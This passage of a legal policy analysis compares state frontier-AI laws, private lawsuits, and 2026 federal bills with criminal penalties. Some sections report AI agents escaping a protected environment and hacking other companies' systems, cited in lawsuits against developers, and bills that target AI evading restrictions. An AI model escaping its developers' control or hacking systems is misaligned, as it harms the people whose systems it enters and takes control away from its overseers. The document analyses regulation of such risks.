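Federal pressure cannot explain why drafters first chose civil penalties, because New York's sponsors wrote them into the RAISE Act in March 2025, before the House voted on its ban. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Federal pressure better explains why later drafters stayed close to California's text, though the evidence for this in Illinois is thin. Pritzker sounded more annoyed than frightened, complaining that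 Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Matching laws also share legal weaknesses, so if a court struck down one of the three, the other two would probably be vulnerable.

### How much does a third copy count?

The three legislatures did not separately conclude that civil penalties work best. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois act as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York", and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set".

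The gaps Illinois's law shares with the earlier state laws are better evidence of copying than the good ideas they share, because drafters working independently could have the same good ideas but would be very unlikely to leave the same gaps. Illinois ties the fine to severity without defining it, as California does, and raises the maximum for a "subsequent" violation without explaining how to count one, as New York does. Its penalty section does not mention injunctions, and the law counts the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt.

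Copying California's text was sensible for legislators with about two weeks to pass a bill, because it had already survived lobbying and a governor's review. But SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when the Illinois Senate voted, too little time to learn whether its penalties changed how companies behaved. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports copying the disclosure duties, but it doesn't settle who should be able to sue over a lie or whether the person who told it should face prison.

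The audits show that Illinois legislators were willing to change the text they borrowed. They also knew about private suits, which the state's biometric privacy law allows, so their decision to rule them out carries some weight as an independent judgement. It would carry more if the companies had opposed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the finished bill, including the audits. It is hard to guess whether either would have supported a bill that allowed private suits, though Anthropic had backed SB 3261, which included liability for harm to children, a month earlier.

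## Private lawsuits: kept in California's chatbot law, left out of its frontier law

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that talk like people and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. SB 243 lets people sue a company that injures them by violating the law. That private right of action was in the bill by March 2025, and legislators kept it even as they cut much of the rest. SB 53's drafters never gave the public such a right.

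### The two remedy clauses

SB 53 lets the state recover its penalty in "a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The word "only" prevents private citizens and other public lawyers, such as district attorneys, from seeking that penalty.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives a right to sue to anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation". A user who merely notices a missing warning has no case, because the user must show real harm and prove that the violation caused it. A user who wins can get a court order, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum helps people whose harm is hard to measure in dollars, and recovering legal costs makes small cases worth a lawyer's time.

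| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over a breach of the main duties | Attorney general | Anyone the breach injures |
| Must someone have been hurt? | No | Yes |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Who receives it | The state | The injured person |
| Court order | Not mentioned | Yes |

SB 243 names no state enforcer and sets no civil penalty. The attorney general could still sue a chatbot company under more general laws, but only users can seek the remedy the bill created.

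### Why chatbot users got the right

SB 243 protects people whom a court can identify. A company must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, argued for these duties by citing the cases of individual teenagers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the March text, describes Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after forming a close attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. It also describes a 17-year-old with autism who began harming himself after a chatbot raised the idea. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots*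 shows Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, standing beside Padilla at a press conference in July. In his *Letter to Colleague* (2025), Padilla told other senators that the bill would give families "a private right to pursue legal actions".

SB 53 deals with disasters that have not happened, so no victim could appear beside Wiener to describe one. AB 621, another law from the same autumn, fits this explanation. It lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), and the victim in such a case is the person depicted.

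Easier proof of harm is a less convincing explanation for why legislators chose private suits for chatbots. Chat logs preserve what the chatbot wrote, but a family still has to show that a missing reminder or a poor protocol led to the injury, and the company will point to illness, bullying or trouble at home. SB 243 does not make that link easier to prove. The poisoning victims in the hypothetical case of Tallow AI, which lied about its outside tests, might have better evidence, because Tallow's logs would contain the recipe the poisoner followed.

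A third possible reason is the kind of duty involved, since a developer that publishes its safety report a month late injures nobody in particular. But SB 243 has duties of this kind too. Companies must publish details of their suicide protocols and, from July 2027, send yearly figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The drafters did not need to exempt these duties from private suits, because the injury requirement already prevents people from suing over a missing report that has not harmed them.

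The same clause would have worked in SB 53. It would rarely have helped anyone sue over a late report, but it could have helped when a developer broke its own safety framework. If Tallow had promised that two outside teams would test its safeguards but used only one, the victims could have argued that the second team would have found the flaw. The difference in duties explains why a private right would do less in SB 53, but not why the law has none.

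Politics is the remaining possible explanation. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed both bills. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), TechNet and its allies asked legislators to give enforcement of SB 243 to "a single enforcer, such as the Attorney General". They lost on that point but won many others. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a later analysis for the Senate, records that the Assembly significantly narrowed the duties, removed outside audits and delayed the start date. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 1.

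The July analysis lists only a handful of organisations supporting Padilla's bill, including groups of paediatricians and child psychiatrists. But a trade association would have struggled to argue in public that Megan Garcia should have to wait for the attorney general.

Wiener was in nearly the opposite position. He was reviving a bill that had failed, his office was promoting SB 53 as imposing no new liability for harms, and Anthropic had endorsed it. A private right of action for injured people would have contradicted that claim and might have lost him the endorsement. No version of SB 1047 had included such a right either. This history probably explains the difference between the two laws better than any principle about which duties suit private enforcement. Newsom signed both laws, so he had no blanket objection to private suits over AI.

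### Illinois's fingerprint law

Both supporters and opponents of private rights of action tend to cite Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for actual damages or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

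The law produced few cases for its first several years. Then in *Rosenbach* (2019), a mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags because it had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without proper consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a person could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. SB 243 rules out such suits because it requires injury in fact.

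In 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit under the act against Facebook, which had scanned faces in users' photographs to suggest names for them. About 1.6 million people claimed a share and got roughly $400 each. In 2022 the first jury to hear a case under the act found that the railway company BNSF had recklessly violated it 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints. At $5,000 per violation, the damages came to $228 million. The judge later threw out the award because a jury should have decided the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

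In *Cothron* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that the restaurant chain White Castle committed a separate violation each time a worker scanned a finger to use company computers or see a pay stub. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, none of whom had to show that anyone had misused their fingerprints. The majority said that trial judges could award less, and invited the legislature to reconsider.

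Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method owes that person for only one violation. At the full $5,000 for each of the 9,500 workers, White Castle would have owed $47.5 million. The amendment left the private right of action in place. Governor Pritzker signed it and later signed the state's frontier AI law.

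### What the Illinois cases prove

The best argument for private suits comes from comparing Illinois with Texas. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it. Users in Illinois began suing Facebook in 2015, while Texas brought no case under its law until 2022, when it sued Facebook's owner, Meta. For more than a decade, companies in Texas had little to fear from the law, despite its penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. But Texas won $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice the Illinois settlement, and the money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned.

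Attorneys general have many other laws to enforce and few staff who understand AI. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists". Attorneys general are also politicians, and one who hopes to become governor may hesitate to sue companies that employ thousands of voters and could fund a rival. A private lawyer working for a share of the damages doesn't have that political concern and can bring a case that the state would rather avoid.

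The same lawyer also has less reason to leave trivial cases alone. TechNet's coalition warned that SB 243 would expose companies to suits over a glitch that delayed one of the reminders due every three hours. The injury requirement rules out most such suits, because a child who wasn't harmed by a late reminder cannot sue. It doesn't fully resolve the complaint about settlements, because a company facing a small chance of losing billions may pay to end even a weak case. The White Castle figures show how quickly a fixed sum per violation can reach that level.

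A badly drafted right to sue could do the same to an AI company. If a million people used Tallow's model after it published its false report, and each could claim $1,000, Tallow would face claims of $1 billion, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. But the danger comes from combining fixed damages with a right to sue without injury. A legislature could avoid it by letting only injured people sue, and only for their actual losses. Many of the companies sued in Illinois were also ordinary employers that used fingerprint time clocks, while a frontier law covers a few very rich developers that already have large legal departments.

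TechNet's coalition also preferred a single enforcer because companies could learn from its cases, while private suits often end in confidential settlements. This is a fair point about suits by individuals, but a judge must publicly approve a class action settlement, and attorneys general settle many of their cases too. Companies learned more about the Illinois law from *Rosenbach* and *Cothron*, which both began as private suits, than from any official guidance.

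Inconsistent rulings seem a more serious problem for AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed SB 243 on free speech grounds, said in its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody could tell what counted as an adequate suicide protocol. In private suits, different juries could reach different answers, and a company would have to run one chatbot that satisfied them all. An attorney general could at least choose one interpretation and stick to it. Juries could also disagree if they had to decide whether a developer's description of its safety testing was misleading.

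Private suits might also lead developers to pad their reports, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted they would under SB 1047. Developers might also avoid writing about the risks they really worry about, because a frank admission can become evidence. Attorneys general can use admissions too, so excluding private suits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

On balance, the Illinois record supports a narrow private right to sue for people actually injured by a developer's violation. It is an equally poor argument for copying the Illinois damages clause and for barring all private suits.

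### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 does let one group of employees sue, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A Tallow researcher who tested whether the model would help with toxins would qualify, but a salesman who read the testers' findings would not.

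If Tallow fired the researcher, she would need to show only that her report probably contributed to the firing. Tallow would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She could ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider whether leaving her without a job might deter her colleagues from speaking up. Tallow could not suspend such an order merely by appealing.

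The whistleblower section itself mentions only injunctions and legal fees, although Latham & Watkins lists damages among the remedies. The section preserves remedies under other laws, including California's general whistleblower statute, which lets workers recover lost pay and other damages. A sensible lawyer would sue under both, and the salesman could sue under the older general statute.

But her case would be about the firing, so she could not use it to make Tallow correct the false report or pay the people it had helped to poison.

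### Ordinary injury claims

The poisoning victims could still sue Tallow for negligence, as they could have before SB 53. Megan Garcia likewise relied on existing law when she sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, before SB 243 was passed. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

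SB 53 may help such plaintiffs indirectly. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. Tallow would reply that SB 53 concerns incidents with more than 50 victims and that its model helped poison six. The victims could cite the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment" of frontier models. Even if the presumption failed, they could show the jury Tallow's published framework and ask why the company had not done what it thought necessary.

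Under another 2025 law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Latham & Watkins. That would help people injured by an AI agent acting on its own. It would help less in a suit against Tallow, which would blame the poisoner rather than the AI.

### Borrowing SB 53's duties

A more inventive route is to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts read "unlawful" so broadly that a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other statute as unfair competition, even if that statute has no private right of action. California lawyers call this borrowing.

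The state's Supreme Court applied this idea broadly in *Rose* (2013). Bank customers claimed that Bank of America had broken a federal law on disclosing account fees. Congress had once let customers sue under that law but later repealed that right. The court allowed the case anyway, because the customers were suing under California's statute and Congress had left state remedies in place. Another law generally blocks a borrowed claim only by barring it, not merely by failing to create a private right to sue.

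SB 53's wording does not seem to stop private plaintiffs from basing suits under other laws on violations of the act. The word "only" applies to suits for the civil penalty, which those plaintiffs would not be seeking. The California Legislature also wrote that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Legislators knew how to block such suits but did not do so in SB 53, whereas the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 expressly bars using its provisions as the basis for a private right of action under any other law.

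A developer would argue that the legislature wanted one enforcer for the whole law because it gave the penalty to the attorney general. It might add that the saving clause protects only existing remedies, and a suit over a safety framework is new. The second argument is weak, since the Unfair Competition Law has long allowed plaintiffs to base claims on violations of statutes passed after it. The first is stronger, but *Rose* makes it difficult to sustain. New York's drafters left less room for this dispute by stating that their act creates no private right of action.

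Most victims would gain little from a right to sue. Proposition 64, which voters passed in 2004, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A plaintiff who sues over a false statement must ordinarily have relied on it. Tallow's poisoning victims had never read its report. A hospital that bought access to the model because the report called it safe would have a much stronger claim.

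Even the hospital could not recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, which only lets private plaintiffs get back money the company took from them and ask for an injunction. The hospital might recover its subscription fees and get an order making Tallow correct the report. Public lawyers can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the same law. They include district attorneys, who cannot seek the penalty in SB 53.

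Lily Li, a lawyer interviewed by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expects consumers to use SB 53's disclosures as evidence in suits over unfair and deceptive practices. In such a suit, the customer does not have to prove that Tallow violated SB 53, because a false claim that persuaded someone to buy the product may be deceptive anyway. SB 53 makes these suits easier to bring by requiring companies to put more claims in writing.

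### The attempt to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. The groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) want a court order barring the companies from further developing the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

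Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. It goes on to list other intrusions, including access to an Australian government healthcare database. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from a small AI news site, lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

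- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

News reports describe the underlying wrong as a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or property of the community at large, rather than a breach of SB 53. Ten California cities and counties have used nuisance law over a product before, suing former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But those plaintiffs were public bodies, and the toxic paint was already on people's walls.

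The groups first have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association* (2023) the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' organisation sue the insurer Aetna on the grounds that the organisation's staff had spent time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit could not count, so the companies will probably ask for detailed records.

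The claims about hacking and lost control look stronger than the claim that developing very intelligent AI is itself unlawful. A judge can examine a past intrusion and order a company to contain its agents better. An order to stop developing AI would require the judge to weigh the risks and benefits of an entire industry, and California courts sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy questions. SB 53 regulates developers without declaring their work lawful. The companies may still argue that it permits frontier development on certain conditions, but the state's Supreme Court has held that failing to prohibit a practice is different from authorising it.

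Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites a securities filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic said the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Securities law encourages companies to disclose such risks. But a lawyer reviewing the next safety framework will notice how quickly the plaintiffs used the admission, and may suggest vaguer wording.

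Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of 13 November. If the case goes ahead, the court will consider whether the companies must stop AI development. Bot Mutiny also noted a CBS News report of a separate private suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow it.

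## Congress (2026): a bill with prison terms and its rivals

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban some of the frontier development that the groups suing in San Francisco want a judge to halt, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Two competing proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, are much closer to the state laws, although the FRONTIER Act also includes prison terms for anyone who willfully defies an emergency order.

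### What the bill would ban

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind.

Before releasing the bill's text, Sanders and Casar had given a wider definition in a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covered any system that could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that existing models fit that definition. The version Stan describes is harder to meet, though a jury would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how many domains make "most".

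The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but might be a step toward superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside a company.

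Two of those verbs, "possess" and "fund", cover many people outside the big laboratories. A graduate student who downloads a capable open model possesses it, and an investor who buys new shares in a developer is arguably funding its models. By contrast, the penalties in the three state laws apply to large developers.

Work on "advanced" systems would stop at once. These are systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had set clear rules, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by never funding the department. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

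### Who could go to prison

Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Suppose engineers at Tallow AI, the invented company, warn that its next model will probably be able to do AI research on its own. The chief technology officer hopes they are wrong and approves the training, but they turn out to be right. She did not intend to build a banned system or know that she was building one, but a jury could find her reckless.

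Opponents of SB 1047 exaggerated when they warned that a researcher could go to prison for misjudging a risk, but that fear is much more reasonable under this bill. An officer who had never considered the risk would be protected at first, because recklessness requires awareness. She would lose that protection once tests showed that the finished model had one of the traits, because she would then knowingly possess such a model.

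Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that, as of early September, Sanders's office had not explained how this would work. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes it as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. American companies usually get their charters from a state, so the federal government would be revoking charters it had not issued. The new federal charters would make this easier, because the department could revoke charters it had issued itself.

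Judges may still hesitate to close a company. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, which is chartered in New York. A judge ruled out dissolution in 2022 because milder remedies could address the alleged wrongdoing.

Stoll reports that Sanders's office likened the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon. A different crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, carries a maximum of 20 years. The sentence in the AI bill is therefore lighter than the one for building a bomb, but the crime is easier to commit because recklessness is enough. The recklessness standard matters because a developer may find out what a model can do only after training it, whereas nobody builds a nuclear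 weapon by accident.

### Would it ban models already in use?

Reason mainly objects that the list of traits would outlaw systems that frontier companies already have. It cites the bill's sponsors, who attributed two of the listed abilities to today's models when they introduced the bill, saying that the models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

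The article also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the company's use of AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. Reason argues that a prosecutor could avoid that dispute by relying on "automate", which has no such qualifier. That is a little too confident, because a defence lawyer would reply that a model that writes code under supervision automates only some steps of research. Still, few officers would want to risk 20 years in prison on that reading.

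The sponsors more or less accept the objection. They want to restrict existing systems because they think those systems are already dangerous. "You hit the brakes," Sanders said when he introduced the bill. When Casar was asked on a podcast how a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) would work, he pointed to this bill, which uses the phrase once without defining it.

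The answer is consistent as policy but awkward as criminal law. Companies with such models, and anyone who had downloaded one, could become offenders on the day the ban began unless it gave them time to delete or change the models.

Some people who want strong regulation also opposed the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. He also accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejected a permanent ban that the United States would impose alone. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but it does not make the ban depend on getting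 them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill adopts the main duties in the state laws, including a yearly outside audit like the one in Illinois, and adds federal supervision. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue.

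The biggest developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over that period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That should make verifiers less willing to please their clients.

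The bill also closes one of the gaps shared by the three state laws. It counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable incident, so a developer could not wait until a stolen model had hurt someone before reporting the theft.

The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). If a court decided that Tallow's misleading safety report broke the duty to publish a proper one, and that the violation continued for the eight months before the poisoning, the maximum penalty would be about $240 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation under California's law.

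The bill's reporting requirement would also expose developers to prosecution under an existing law. The bill requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models to a new official in the Commerce Department. A person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the statement was not under oath. If Tallow's chief technology officer repeated her claim about the outside testers in such a report, a federal prosecutor could charge her. She would face much the same threat as under SB 1047's perjury clause, but no one would have had to defend a new criminal provision in public.

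The summary lists no private right of action, but it states that the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so Tallow's poisoning victims could presumably still sue for negligence.

The state frontier laws would fare worse, because the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as targets. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that duties already in force would survive, but that reading plainly conflicts with the summary. The attorneys general of those states would lose their own statutes but could enforce a federal one with far higher maximum penalties.

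An earlier draft would have displaced state laws on model development for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's summary of the later bill gives no end date. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the later bill's uniform standards as an alternative to different rules in each state.

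### An order to stop

The bill's criminal provision concerns emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and requires a written finding, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. Each order must list the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and the developer can then go to court.

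A developer that ignores an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million over the life of a final order. A willful violation would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to PolicyRisk.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

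Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on both points. Under the Act, the Secretary can act first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under the draft the model could presumably stay in use until a judge ruled. Going to court first is defensible, because an administration could invoke safety to punish a company it disliked. The delay might also be short, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. It is harder to see what the public gains from letting anyone call themselves an evaluator.

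The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Its reply addressed how many state laws the draft would override, but not the complaints about evaluators or the court's role. Overriding state laws is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's earlier support for both SB 53 and the Illinois act.

Anthropic's approach could still put someone in prison, even if the bill had no criminal penalties. Federal judges can jail people for contempt if they willfully disobey a court order, so an executive who released a model after a judge had forbidden it would risk jail.

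### Why prison fits a ban better than a safety plan

A ban specifies an act, and a prosecutor can prove that someone did it knowingly. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is the clearest example. A company's records show how many operations it used to train a model, and its managers know the number because they paid for the computing.

A duty to manage risk well is much harder to turn into a crime. Under the U.S. Congress text of the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. To convict on that test, jurors would have to compare, say, a chance of faster cancer research with a chance of a man-made plague, and decide beyond reasonable doubt that the company had weighed them wrongly. Experts would testify for both sides. The accused officer would say she had sincerely thought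 the benefits were greater, and it would be very hard to show that she was lying. The bill sensibly has a verifier judge whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

American workplace safety law makes a similar distinction. An employer who willfully breaks a specific federal safety standard, and so causes a worker's death, can go to prison for up to six months. Breaching the law's general duty to keep a workplace free of serious recognised hazards leads only to civil penalties.

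Other countries, however, have drawn that line elsewhere. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 makes it a crime for an employer not to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A director whose consent or neglect contributed can go to prison for up to two years. A legislature could therefore criminalise poor management of AI risk, but juries would have to judge a field with far less settled practice than factories have.

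AI bills built around safety processes have criminalized narrower acts. Early versions of SB 1047 would have made it a crime to knowingly swear to a false certificate, and the Illinois act makes it a misdemeanour to retaliate against a whistleblower. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer faces prison only after an official has decided that a model is too dangerous and has told the developer exactly what to stop doing. The jury then decides only whether the developer willfully disobeyed, so a ten-year sentence is easier to justify than it would be for failing to foresee the danger.

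| Text | Crime | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Swearing to a false certificate | Willful, knowing the statement is false | 4 years |
| FRONTIER Act | Breaking an emergency order | Willful | 10 years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Recklessness is enough | 20 years |

The third bill fits the distinction less well than its title suggests. Whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence is a prediction, and whether an officer was reckless depends on how seriously she should have taken a warning. Both tests require the kind of contested judgement that a ban is supposed to avoid, and the bill carries the longest prison term of the three. The sponsors could fix much of this by requiring knowledge rather than recklessness and by replacing the listed traits with thresholds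 that a developer can measure. They could also make possession a crime only after the new department had ordered a company to delete a particular model.

Other federal proposals tie penalties to testing. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The state laws, by contrast, set maximum penalties but no minimums. Compliance with the bill would also be fairly easy to check, since a company either hands over its model for testing or does not.

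The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a newer proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent testing before a company used or released a system that might be dangerous, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no later action. The Senate version of the Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493, had not moved past introduction. No member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft.

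Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that a smaller version of his bill, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. The new bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which his first bill does not do.

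## Enforcement in practice: what attorneys general have the staff and evidence to do

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, so California offers the first real test of whether an attorney general can enforce a frontier AI law. As of 5 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not publicly sought the SB 53 penalty from any company, and no settlement under the law was publicly known. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over AI agents that hacked another company, but the title page of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. The case may still test SB 53's duties, because a breach of SB 53 can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

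### The first public accusation

SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the accusation concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level, such as measures to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

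OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

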